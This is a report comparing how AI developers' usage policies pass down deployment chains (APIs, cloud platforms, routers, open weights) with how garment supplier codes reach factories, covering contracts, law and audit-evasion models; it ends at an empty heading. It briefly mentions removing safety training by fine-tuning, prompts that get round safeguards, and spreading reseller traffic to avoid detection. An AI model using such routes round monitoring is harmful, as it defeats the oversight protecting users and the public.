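# Do AI usage policies propagate through deployment chains the way supplier codes of conduct do?

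## What usage policies and supplier codes are, and how each travels along a chain

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is an AI developer's binding list of forbidden or restricted uses of its models, such as writing malware or harassing people. A supplier code of conduct is a buyer's written set of standards on labour, safety or the environment that its suppliers must meet. In both cases, a private company writes rules that must reach people it does not deal with directly. Clothing brands began adopting supplier codes in the early 1990s, and researchers have since documented extensively how the codes have fared in factories. AI usage policies are much newer and there is little evidence about them, so this report asks how far the evidence on supplier codes can serve as a guide.

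### One request and one order

A programmer working in Zed, a code editor with AI features, can connect it to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through a single account. If the programmer picks Claude, a family of models developed by Anthropic, OpenRouter may fill the request through Amazon Bedrock, the platform on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models for its customers. In May 2026 OpenRouter's *Providers* page listed Bedrock among 67 suppliers, and its *Amazon Bedrock* page listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the models available through Bedrock. The request passes from the user to the editor, the router and then the cloud platform, and Anthropic's policy has to pass through the same firms in the opposite direction to reach the user. The firms and people between a developer and the final use form a deployment chain. Each step in a chain, counted from the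 firm that wrote the rule, is a tier.

Written terms extend the usage policy far down the deployment chain. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock under its own terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Customers and their users may use the model only in compliance with Anthropic's Usage Policy. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) require customers to hold their own users and customers to each model's terms. This is a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges one party to impose the same rule on the next. Zed's *Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) lists seven providers, including Anthropic and OpenRouter, whose policies apply alongside Zed's own terms.

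The policy can still get lost at many points along the chain. OpenRouter warns that its list of model terms may contain incorrect or missing entries, and leaves it to each customer to read the terms. The programmer may never open Zed's page. On Bedrock, Amazon handles the request but did not write the policy. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology that provides Claude on Bedrock gives Anthropic no access to what customers send or what the model returns, except for certain designated models. The account Amazon deals with is presumably OpenRouter's, unless the programmer supplies their own Amazon key.

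The garment chain is a real case. According to The Daily Star's *Wal-Mart blocks shipment from a Bangladeshi firm*, the New York sourcing company Success Apparel ordered 336,000 women's shorts for Walmart, worth $1.2 million, from Simco Dresses, a Bangladeshi exporter. Simco passed part of the order to Tuba Group, intending it for a Tuba factory with a reputation for compliance, but Tuba moved the work to another of its factories, Tazreen Fashions. On 24 November 2012, five months before the Rana Plaza building collapse, a fire at Tazreen killed 112 workers. Walmart knew about Simco but not that Tazreen was sewing its clothes.

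Here the rule was lost when the order moved from one factory to another. A Reuters investigation in the Press Herald found that Walmart's audits had rated the intended factory "yellow", which meant suppliers could place orders there, but Tazreen was not on the list of authorised factories. Tuba's managing director, Delwar Hossain, confirmed that the order came from a subcontractor but said nobody had told him it was for Walmart. If so, he could not have known whose code applied. The WSR Network, a labour-rights group, adds that Walmart had removed Tazreen from its approved list earlier in 2012, and that several Walmart suppliers kept using the factory.

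Accounts conflict on how much Simco knew. The Daily Star reported that Tuba moved the work without Simco's knowledge. Simco's chairman told Reuters, in a story carried by HuffPost, that the company had learned that some 25,000 pieces had been diverted and was trying to get the fabric back when the fire broke out. Either way, this was unauthorised subcontracting, in which a supplier passes an order to another factory without the buyer's consent.

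### Where supplier codes came from

Supplier codes grew out of the campaigns against sweatshops. Levi Strauss dates its guidelines to 1991 and, in Levi Strauss' *Code of Conduct*, calls itself the first multinational to have comprehensive ones. Nike, an early target of campaigners, followed in 1992, according to Reuters Events. In 1995 officials raided a sweatshop in El Monte, California, over slavery, according to the government chronology in ITCILO's *Apparel Industry Partnership's Agreement*. Two years later President Clinton announced an accord between garment makers, unions and rights groups, which some outside groups criticised at once (Branigin, 1997, *Clinton, Garment Makers Hail Accord on Sweatshops*). By then codes were already common among large firms. In a 1996 survey for the US Department of Labor, Rosen, Jaffe and Perez-Lopez got usable answers from 42 of 48 big retailers and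 clothing manufacturers, and 36 of the 42 had a policy against child labour in the goods they imported. Some had a formal code, while others sent letters to suppliers, asked for signed certificates, or made the ban a contractual duty by writing it into purchase orders and letters of credit.

In *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime*, LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne (2017) describe how audits of compliance with supplier codes spread alongside outsourcing after the mid-1990s. Buyers usually rely on the social audit, an inspection of a factory against the buyer's code, generally by a paid outside firm. A well-known response is audit evasion, in which the factory hides violations from the auditor instead of correcting them.

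### What AI developers forbid

The closest AI equivalent of the Labor Department's survey is Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Klyman looked for binding restrictions in developers' terms of service, the licences of their main models and any separate guidelines those documents referred to, and found them for 30 developers. Klyman read the policies line by line, listed 127 distinct restrictions, and recorded which ones each developer's policy explicitly contained.

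The policies differed widely in April 2024. Anthropic's contained 69 of the restrictions, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute's only 6. Twenty-six developers banned misinformation or disinformation in some form, but only seven explicitly banned content about weapons. These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Klyman coded a restriction as present only where the wording was nearly identical, so a difference in drafting can look like a difference in substance. All 30 policies also forbade illegal content in general terms, which covers a good deal that the shorter lists leave out.

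The variety among policies is still a practical problem for platforms that distribute several developers' models. AWS offered models from seven developers at the time, including itself. Klyman measured the similarity of two developers' policies as the share of the 127 restrictions that both included or both lacked. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against each of the other six. A platform that wanted to enforce every policy faithfully would have needed a separate enforcement system for each, and Klyman found little evidence that platforms had built any.

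Developers disclosed little about their own enforcement either. In an earlier post under the same title, Klyman reported that in 2023 only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when they took enforcement action. Disclosure was somewhat better in the later round of transparency reports covered in the 2024 paper. Of 14 developers, 10 gave some high-level details about enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they explained their decisions to users. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. All of this is a baseline from 2024, and several developers have since rewritten their terms.

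### Passed on, enforced, obeyed

In this report, propagation has three levels: a firm passes the rule on in writing, the next tier enforces it, and the people at the end of the chain obey it. OpenRouter's flow-down clause is evidence only about the first level. Enforcement would mean that OpenRouter or its customers look for violations and act on them, and obedience would mean that the programmer using Zed follows the rule.

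*The portrayal of effectiveness of supplier codes of conduct* (Vandenbroucke, 2023), a review of 33 empirical studies, uses "decoupling" for the gap between a formal policy and daily practice, and distinguishes two forms of it. In the first, a company adopts a code but never puts it into effect. In the second, the company puts the code into effect, with audits, ratings and follow-up visits, but conditions for workers do not change.

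People and firms can obey a rule that has not affected their conduct. Vandenbroucke separates compliance, which is mere agreement between conduct and rule, from effectiveness, which requires that the rule changed the conduct. A factory that pays the minimum wage because the local labour inspectorate insists on it complies with a brand's code even if its manager has never read the code. Similarly, Klyman points out that most AI users have no interest in generating prohibited content. Someone who never wanted to write malware obeys the ban on malware whether or not the ban reached them. A low rate of misuse at the end of a deployment chain is therefore weak evidence that the usage policy propagated, unless one also knows what the rate would have been without the policy.

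### What carries an AI rule

A company passes its supplier code down the chain as a document and backs it with occasional visits to suppliers. An AI developer passes its usage policy down by contract, but it can also build part of the policy into the technology.

A built-in safeguard is a limit that the developer trains into the model, so it goes wherever the model goes unless somebody alters it. For GPT-4, OpenAI reduced the amount of inappropriate erotic material in the training data and then trained the model further to refuse certain requests. Hosted safeguards are the filters, logging and account review that the firm running the model applies. On Google Cloud, for example, automated classifiers look for suspicious prompts, Google may store those prompts for up to 90 days, and employees may then review them and contact the customer. If the customer does not address the problem, Google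 may cut off access. However, customers on Google's negotiated master agreement are exempt from this prompt logging by default, and others can apply for an exemption.

How much of this remains depends on the route by which the model reaches its user.

| Route | Contract | Built-in safeguard | Hosted safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | Binds the customer directly | Survives | Developer runs it |
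| Cloud platform | Developer's terms apply beside the platform's | Survives | Platform runs it; developer usually sees no content |
| Intermediary | Survives only if each tier passes it on | Survives | Original host still runs it, at a greater distance from the user |
| Open weights | Survives as a licence | Survives until somebody alters the model | Developer's does not survive; a new host may add its own |

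An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model. With a direct API, the developer controls all three carriers. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate its usage policies and allow customers to build applications for their own end users. A firm that builds a model into its product this way is an integrator. It adds a second tier to the chain, over which the developer has less control. Anthropic's standard commercial terms bind both the customer and the customer's users to its policy, but much of the enforcement against those users falls to the integrator. Anthropic advises integrators to make sure their customers understand the permitted uses, and to warn, slow down or suspend repeat violators.

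When a cloud platform hosts a model, the platform takes over the hosted safeguards from the model's developer. Microsoft does not share prompts or outputs with the developers whose models it hosts under its serverless arrangement, and its filter screens content only if filtering is enabled. AWS lists the developers' usage policies separately from its own abuse detection, which aims to prevent breaches of the AWS policy. Google states that it also uses its monitoring to ensure adherence to Anthropic's terms. A platform may therefore be checking for compliance with the developer's policy, its own, or only the rules they share.

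Anthropic has begun to take some of this back for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, its data-retention policy for these models has also covered cloud customers who previously had an agreement that nobody would keep their data. By August, Google Cloud's documentation required customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. The arrangement was still changing that autumn, when Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* described a planned system that would let customers store the logs themselves while Anthropic ran the detection, with equivalent controls for direct and cloud customers. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no retention until the new system reached them.

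An intermediary is a service that gives others direct access to a developer's model, such as a reseller, a router like OpenRouter, or an AI gateway. The model still refuses the same things, and the original host can still filter requests, but it becomes harder to link a request to a person. OpenRouter can partly make up for this. It reserves the right to block inputs and to screen for known child sexual abuse material and malware, though Anthropic's list of forbidden uses is far longer than those two items, and OpenRouter accepts no obligation to control what its customers send.

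Open-weight models are the extreme case, because anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer's servers. The only contract left is a behavioural-use licence, which forbids named uses and usually requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass the ban on. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released the weights of their main models, and Klyman notes that they have few ways of monitoring what happens next. The download includes the built-in safeguard, but anyone who has the weights can train it away. The safeguard can also fail on the other routes. Klyman cites research in which further training through a developer's own API removed a model's safety training, and other work in which cleverly worded prompts got round it.

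### How the two kinds of chain differ

A supplier code applies to the companies that sell to the rule-maker, while a usage policy applies to the rule-maker's customers. Walmart can stop paying a supplier that violates its code and lose only a source of goods, whereas Anthropic loses revenue when it drops a customer. A brand can also work against its own code by bargaining down the prices it pays suppliers, which has no obvious counterpart in AI. Edward Hertzman, who runs a trade publication on sourcing, told Reuters of companies where one department campaigns for fair wages while the sourcing department asks for clothes 10 to 20 percent cheaper.

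A supplier code governs how people make a product before the brand receives it, while a usage policy governs what people do with a product after they have it. Under a code, the brand therefore has one last chance to refuse the goods, as Walmart did when Simco's first shipment of 130,000 pieces reached Los Angeles.

Rule-makers also differ in how much they can see. A brand sees a factory only on audit days, and even then not all of it, because private auditors, as LeBaron and colleagues note, cannot require an owner to open a locked door. After the Tazreen fire, the head of the Bangladeshi garment exporters' association defended Walmart by saying, "Inspection every single hour, every single moment is not possible." A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use continuously, at least in the sense that every request passes through its machines. But it can see a request without knowing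 its purpose. AWS concedes that safety mechanisms cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate business need, and gives the example of police analysts who have to review threatening messages.

Finally, a developer or host can cut off access at once. Under the Bedrock terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer when it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is breaking the policy. OpenRouter may do the same to its own customers, including at a developer's request. A brand can cancel an order just as quickly, but replacing the factory takes longer. One Bangladeshi manufacturer told Reuters that suppliers subcontracted because there were not enough compliant factories to fill the orders. Cancellation also affects people who broke no rule. When Walmart refused Simco's shorts, the exporters' association warned that nearly 1,500 workers would lose their jobs. ISHN, an industrial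 safety trade magazine, later reported that Walmart had accepted its existing Simco orders to soften the effect on workers. Developers cannot cut off access to open-weight models in the same way, because they cannot recall copies already downloaded.

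## What contracts and laws require each tier to pass on

A contract shows what a firm promised, whether the person at the end of a chain agreed to anything, and who could act if that person broke a rule. It doesn't show whether the firm kept its promises. The ban on malware is easy to trace across documents because it appears in both OpenAI's policy and the licence terms of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models.

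### From the developer to its customer's users

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November 2026, forbid "malicious or abusive cyber activity". They bind a business customer through a separate contract, the Services Agreement, which incorporates them. The May 2025 edition of that agreement requires the customer to follow the policies and not to permit its end users to break them. The customer is also responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through an application it built.

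An app's users have promised OpenAI nothing, because the agreement is only between OpenAI and the integrator. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, states in its customer agreement that giving end users access creates no direct contract between them and xAI, and that the customer remains responsible for each of them. OpenAI's malware ban therefore binds an app's users only if the integrator includes it in its own terms.

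OpenAI's general terms do not require integrators to pass its rules on to their users. They make the integrator responsible for the result and let it choose the means. An integrator that never mentions malware to its users has complied if none of them writes any, but if a user writes malware despite a ban, OpenAI can still hold the integrator responsible. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do contain a true flow-down clause, narrower in scope, for a feature that generates synthetic voices. The customer must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not copy a real person's voice without consent, and must require its end users to comply with the same conditions.

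OpenAI can act against a user directly only in some cases. It may ask the customer to suspend an end user's account, and may suspend the account itself if the customer does not do so promptly. This works for an employee who has a login in a company's ChatGPT workspace. Someone using an integrator's app usually has an account only with the integrator, so OpenAI's contractual remedy is to limit or suspend the integrator's access. In a security emergency, the agreement commits OpenAI to reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow.

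The customer must cover OpenAI's losses when a third party sues over the customer's application or over a use that broke the agreement. The agreement caps each side's liability at a year's fees, but the cap does not apply to this indemnity. Most disputes go to arbitration, although either side may ask a court to stop abuse of the service.

OpenAI's usage policies rank last among its contract documents. If the documents conflict, the order form prevails, followed by the service-specific terms and then the agreement, so a negotiated order form can override a usage rule. The May 2025 agreement also binds each customer to the policies in force when it signed, last ordered or renewed, and updates generally do not alter order forms that both sides had already signed. Two integrators can therefore be bound by different editions of the same policy. Databricks, a data platform, also hosts an outdated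 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its own documentation, the October 2025 edition, which lacks the rules added a year later.

### Through a cloud platform

A platform can apply the developer's rules alongside its own or replace them with its own. Amazon applies both to Claude. Anthropic's terms cover Claude on Bedrock, so a customer there is obligated to Anthropic to follow Anthropic's policy and to Amazon to follow Amazon's, and either company may suspend the customer. A customer using Claude on Google Cloud must also follow both Google's rules and Anthropic's.

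Microsoft has done the latter with OpenAI's models on Azure, which it sells under its own product terms. Customers agree to follow Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services, in a contract to which OpenAI is not a party. Microsoft's code overlaps heavily with OpenAI's policy, including its ban on malware, but changes to OpenAI's policy do not bind Azure customers unless Microsoft adopts them. For most other developers' models in its catalogue, Microsoft passes on the developer's terms.

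In both arrangements, the customer's own users are still one contract further down the chain. They have agreed to a ban on malware only if the customer's terms of service include one. The same is true when the customer buys from the developer.

### With the weights themselves

Anyone who uses or distributes Meta's Llama 4 accepts its Community License, published in April 2025, which incorporates an acceptable use policy that bans the creation of malicious code. A firm that passes the model on must include a copy of the licence. On paper, someone who gets the weights fourth-hand is therefore bound to Meta as directly as the first person to download them. Meta may terminate the licence of anyone in breach, who must then delete the model. But Meta has no account to suspend and no routine way to learn who has a copy.

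The OpenRAIL-M licences, which grew out of the BigScience research project, add a flow-down clause. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in any agreement covering it, and must notify later users of them. Each distributor therefore has a duty to bind the next one, in addition to any claims the original developer has. The clause works only if people keep it when they redistribute the model, and measurements of model repositories show that many do not.

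### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior review and approval of any service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models". An application that uses a model to power its own features does not need approval for that reason alone. OpenRouter therefore needs approval. Zed, a code editor, presumably does not, though letting users pick a model by name and chat with it comes close to offering direct access. The rest of the policy still applies to apps that don't need approval.

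According to its policy changelog, OpenAI previously reviewed developers' applications through a 2022 process called "App Review". That October, it began letting developers launch without waiting for a decision. In November, it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on monitoring instead. The new rule brings back approval for intermediaries but not for integrators.

It also settles an ambiguity about routers. The May 2025 agreement forbade customers to resell access to their accounts or trade API keys, and OpenAI's (2026) edition for US government buyers, approved that April, repeats the ban on resale. But the May 2025 agreement also allowed customers to build products on the API and offer them to end users, and a router could argue that it was such a product. A router now needs OpenAI's approval. This may not apply to firms with a signed deal, because OpenAI's *We’re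 updating our Usage Policies* (2026) states that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. Anthropic's commercial terms had already barred customers from reselling its services without express approval.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved intermediaries must also apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and align enforcement across their services. Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reports the same duties and attributes them to a statement by OpenAI. OpenAI's usage policy and its summary of the changes include the approval requirement but not these duties. Intermediaries would be contractually bound by them only if OpenAI makes them a condition of approval. That seems likely, but their exact wording is not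 public.

The wording matters most for coordinated enforcement. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, takes it to mean that if one intermediary bans a user, the others must too. EconoTimes' phrasing fits a weaker duty, under which each company treats a violation the same way across its own services, but a banned user could still sign up with another router.

Either version requires someone to tell users apart. A router typically sends many customers' requests through one API key, so OpenAI sees a single caller and can punish only the whole group. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describe a remedy called the safety identifier. OpenAI's customer gives each of its users a stable code, for example by scrambling an email address with a one-way function, and attaches it to every request. OpenAI can then link a pattern of requests to one person without learning who that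 person is.

For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high threshold gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. If the organisation uses identifiers for its users, OpenAI can instead block the offending user after a high-confidence violation. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* presents this as a benefit to the customer, since one user's misuse is then less likely to disrupt access for others.

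The identifiers are an imperfect way to carry a ban along a chain. OpenAI recommends them but does not require them, at least in its general documentation. It relies on the customer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account and getting a new code. Each customer also creates its own codes, so two routers would usually give the same person different ones, which OpenAI could not match without further information. The current blocks concern risky biology and chemistry, so a malware author might lose access under the policy without this mechanism having caught them.

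OpenAI's reasons for adopting the rule are open to dispute. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says safeguards should be consistent across the services through which people reach its models. Huxiu reports a fuller explanation, in which OpenAI distinguishes protection trained into the model from protection provided by the systems and people around it. Routers weaken only the second kind, and on this reading approval is a way to restore part of it.

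Huxiu also suggests two commercial motives for the approval rule. The first is to keep training data from OpenAI's rivals, since intermediaries handle model outputs in bulk and are well placed to supply them. The suspicion is reasonable because the same policy update tightened the ban on such training, although that ban applies to every customer and does not depend on the approval rule. The second motive is revenue. Some resellers draw on pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts and, according to Huxiu, charge 5 to 30 percent of the official price. OpenAI's terms already forbade reselling accounts, but it is hard to prove where a reseller got them. Under the new rule, OpenAI only has to show that the reseller lacks approval. This helps equally with safety and revenue, so we cannot tell from the rule's text which mattered more.

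The rule will be hardest on services built around anonymity. Huxiu's main example is b.ai, a router that advertises blockchain logins and anonymous payment. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched it in May 2026, and it had passed two million users by early July. Huxiu concludes that b.ai must either change its business substantially or drop OpenAI's models, because it could hardly investigate users it cannot identify. Huxiu also argues that OpenAI could require EasyRouter, a competitor of b.ai, to get its approval even if EasyRouter bought access through a cloud platform. That is doubtful where the platform sells under its own terms, since EasyRouter would then have made no commitment to OpenAI.

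### Anthropic's rule on regions and ownership

Anthropic updated its usage policy eight days before OpenAI's rule took effect, and its restriction depends on who the user is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the policy, in force since 12 November 2026, bars the use of Claude in regions Anthropic does not support. It also bars organisations incorporated or headquartered in those regions, and organisations controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. Anthropic called the change a clarification, as it had already announced a ban on majority-owned companies in September 2025.

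A rule about ownership is hard to enforce down a deployment chain because a filter can check a request for malware but not for who owns the company that sent it. Anthropic can check a direct customer's ownership when the customer opens an account. If the customer goes through a router instead, only the router can ask, and it may know the customer only by an email address and a payment card. OpenAI's agreement sets a simpler limit by forbidding customers and their end users from accessing its services, or offering access to them, outside supported countries. An internet address gives some evidence of location, though researchers have measured widespread breaches of regional limits too.

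### How supplier codes bind the next tier

Supplier codes are older than AI usage policies and address the same problem with similar clauses. The Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group dominated by electronics companies, requires participants to make their next-tier suppliers acknowledge and implement its Code of Conduct. As with OpenRAIL, each company must pass the terms on to the next by contract, so the code stops at the first company that fails to do so.

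Apple states in its Supplier Code of Conduct that the code covers suppliers and their affiliates and subcontractors. Apple has no contract with most subcontractors, so this statement mainly gives it grounds to hold the direct supplier responsible for them. OpenAI's clause on end users works much the same way.

Inditex, the Spanish owner of Zara, goes further. Its code forbids manufacturers to give work to third parties without prior written authorisation, and those that do outsource must answer for the third party's compliance. OpenAI's approval rule works similarly, except that Inditex authorises the next site where the work will happen, while OpenAI authorises the router and leaves decisions about the router's customers to the router.

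Tazreen shows that such clauses can fail. Walmart had a list of authorised factories, but the order still went to one that was not on it. An approval requirement gives the rule-maker a clear breach to punish, but the rule-maker needs some other way to discover it. OpenAI's monitoring makes discovery easier for it than for a clothing brand, but an unapproved reseller can make its traffic harder to detect by spreading it over hundreds of ordinary-looking accounts.

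### Who could go to court

The people a rule is meant to protect usually cannot enforce it. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in 2009, workers at Walmart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh and several other countries sued over conditions that broke its supplier standards. Walmart had written those standards into its supply contracts, along with language about inspecting factories. The workers argued that the contracts existed partly for their benefit and that they could therefore hold Walmart to its promise to monitor.

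The court disagreed, holding that the contracts gave Walmart a right to inspect suppliers but no duty to do so. Walmart had therefore made no promise about inspections that the workers could enforce. The suppliers had promised Walmart that they would meet the standards, but nothing suggested that the parties meant to give workers a claim against Walmart. The court also rejected theories that Walmart was the workers' joint employer or had been negligent towards them, and upheld the dismissal of the case.

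AI contracts rule out the same kind of lawsuit in advance. OpenAI's agreement states that it has no intended third-party beneficiaries and gives outsiders no right to sue under it. OpenAI's terms for developers of apps that run inside ChatGPT also disclaim any obligation to monitor those apps. If someone uses an integrator's product to write malware, the victim cannot sue the integrator for breaking OpenAI's policy. The victim may have other claims, such as negligence, but would have to establish them without relying on the contract.

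Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that the developer's position is much better. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they start from the idea that a licence is permission to do something the licensor could otherwise forbid. For software, the power to forbid comes from copyright. But an automated process produces a model's weights, and the model's outputs often have no human author, so copyright probably protects neither and the developer may have nothing to license.

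A developer can still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who agreed to the contract. Even then, federal copyright law may override a state contract claim that amounts to a complaint about copying. Henderson and Lemley find that laws against computer intrusion and against bypassing technical locks offer limited help. They note that, when they wrote, developers had suspended accounts but had not gone to court for damages or an injunction over these terms. They consider bans on building competing models even weaker than bans on harmful use. They don't see all of this as a loss, since broad private terms can deter research and competition, and they would prefer legislation to decide which uses of AI are unlawful.

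One reply is that a developer hosting its own model does not need copyright to enforce its terms, because it can stop providing the service. For a direct customer or an approved router, the threat of suspension may be more effective than a lawsuit, and suspension takes effect within minutes. For hosted models, this answers much of the argument, but it does not help with open weights, where Meta can rely only on its licence.

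The law on contracts and copyright is also less settled than the word "mirage" suggests. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence restricting the use of a telephone directory on disc, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everybody. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), by contrast, the Second Circuit held that copyright law barred a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics. Under either approach, a ban on malware looks safer than a ban on training rival models, because it concerns harmful conduct rather than the copying of text. None of this helps a developer against an end user several tiers away who never agreed to its terms.

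### What European law adds

Legislators have mostly left supplier codes to private contract, although due diligence laws oblige some large companies to look into their supply chains. By contrast, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. Under Annex XII, this documentation must include the model's "acceptable use policies". The developer therefore has a legal duty to pass its policy one tier down. The article does not require those firms to pass the policy on to their own users, and the Act does not turn the policy's private rules into law.

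The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when it took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they fall into the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable models. Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission from Meta. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a condition disqualifies a model from the exemption.

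A downstream firm can also take on the heavier duties of a provider, the Act's term for the firm answerable for a system or model. Under Article 25, this happens if the firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, such as by turning a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Under a separate test in the Commission's guidelines, a firm that retrains a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that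 went into the original.

When the role of provider passes to a downstream firm, the original provider must cooperate and hand over the necessary technical information. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives AI companies a reason to write broad prohibitions whether or not they intend to enforce them. OpenAI's current policy is narrower. It forbids automating high-stakes decisions in employment, credit and education without human review, but a hiring tool with a human reviewer can still be high-risk under the Act.

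In the United States, comparable federal rules are still proposals. One example is the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would apply product liability to AI developers and to deployers who substantially modify a system.

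## Formal models of audits, hiding and delegation

A contract can oblige a firm to follow a rule, but breaking the rule may still be cheaper, especially if the firm can hide the breach. Researchers in operations management have modeled this choice for factories using game theory, in which each firm does whatever is most profitable given what the others do. Their results are mathematical proofs, so they show what follows from certain assumptions but not how often those assumptions hold for real suppliers.

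### A supplier that can comply or hide

Plambeck and Taylor (2016), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer’s Audit*, model one buyer and one supplier. The buyer decides how intensively to audit. The supplier decides how much care to take over safety and, separately, how much effort to put into hiding problems from the auditor. Taylor's examples of hiding, as reported by the press-release service Newswise, include software that can produce a second set of reports and concealed pipes for wastewater. In the basic version of the model, neither firm knows the other's choice when it makes its own. If the audit then finds a violation, the buyer refuses the order and the supplier loses its profit. If the audit misses a violation, the buyer goes ahead with the order and risks damage to its brand.

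A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a supplier might hide violations. Suppose complying costs the supplier 40, hiding a violation costs 10, and being caught by the buyer costs 100. An audit finds an open violation with probability *a*, and hiding the violation cuts that probability by 70%. The expected cost is then 100*a* for an open violation and 10 + 30*a* for a hidden one.

| Chance that an audit finds an open violation | Cost of violating openly | Cost of hiding | Cost of complying | Cheapest choice | Share of violations found |
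|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 13 | 40 | Violate openly | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 19 | 40 | Hide | 9% |
| 60% | 60 | 28 | 40 | Hide | 18% |

The supplier starts hiding violations once the audit rate *a* passes one in seven, or about 14%. A buyer that raises the rate from 10% to 30% therefore finds slightly fewer violations, although the factory is no safer. Someone reading only the audit reports could mistake the drop for an improvement.

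At an audit rate of 60%, the supplier would comply if being caught cost it more than about 167, if hiding removed less than half the risk, or if hiding itself cost more than 22. Raising the audit rate alone is not enough, because even at 100% the total expected cost of hiding is 40, the same as complying.

### Why more auditing can reduce care

The supplier in the illustration either complies or doesn't, so extra auditing can at worst waste money. In Plambeck and Taylor's model, the supplier chooses how much care to take, and extra auditing can make the factory more dangerous.

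Suppose a factory is audited with probability *a* and hiding succeeds with probability *h*. Auditors then catch an unsafe factory with probability *a*(1 − *h*). Spending on safety protects the supplier's order only in those cases, because a supplier that hides its problems successfully passes anyway. More auditing raises *a*, but it also makes hiding more worthwhile, which raises *h*. If the audit rate rises from 40% to 50% and the success rate of hiding rises from 60% to 70% in response, the chance of catching an unsafe factory falls from 16% to 15%, and the supplier has less reason to spend money on safety.

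The effect of more auditing on care depends on how steeply the cost of hiding rises. Let *C*(*h*) be the cost of hiding with success rate *h*, *C*′ its slope and *C*″ the rate at which the slope increases. More auditing reduces care exactly when (1 − *h*)*C*″(*h*) < *C*′(*h*), which Plambeck and Taylor call the backfiring condition. For example, if the cost rises with the square of *h*, the condition holds whenever hiding works more than half the time. More generally, they show that the condition holds when the supplier is likely to hide successfully.

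Under the same condition, several other policies that seem sensible can backfire. A buyer with more to lose from a scandal audits more, so its supplier hides more and takes less care. Publicising bad audit reports can have the same effect. Lending money to a supplier that is short of cash can reduce its spending on safety, because the supplier spends the loan and some of its old safety budget on hiding.

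But paying the supplier less increases care when the backfiring condition holds. The supplier hides to protect its profit on the order, so it hides less when that profit is smaller, and care becomes more useful again. This conflicts with the common complaint that brands undermine their own codes by bargaining down prices. The complaint may still be right about many factories, because a lower price reduces care in the model when the condition fails.

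Fines can also backfire by leading the buyer to audit less. In one of Plambeck and Taylor's numerical examples, the supplier hides very little, and the buyer introduces a penalty that the supplier must pay it if harm occurs. Because the penalty covers part of the buyer's loss, the buyer cuts its auditing from 0.62 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 means an audit finds every open violation. The chance that the factory is safe falls from 36% to 28%. The same figures imply that the chance that the buyer purchases from an unsafe factory rises from about 25% to 45%. The supplier's profit rises and the buyer's falls.

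Punishing concealment does not always help either. In another example, the success rate of hiding falls from 93% to 71% when the buyer starts dropping suppliers it catches hiding. But the chance that the factory is safe also falls, from 10% to 9.5%, and the buyer again earns less than before.

A buyer facing the backfiring condition would do better to commit in advance to auditing less than it otherwise would, though a company under public pressure would find that an awkward promise to make. The evidence that real suppliers meet the condition is thin, since Plambeck and Taylor rely on anecdotes to suggest that it is common or becoming more so. Their result is a reason to check for hiding before ordering more audits, but not to assume that audits usually do harm.

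### Paying suppliers to own up

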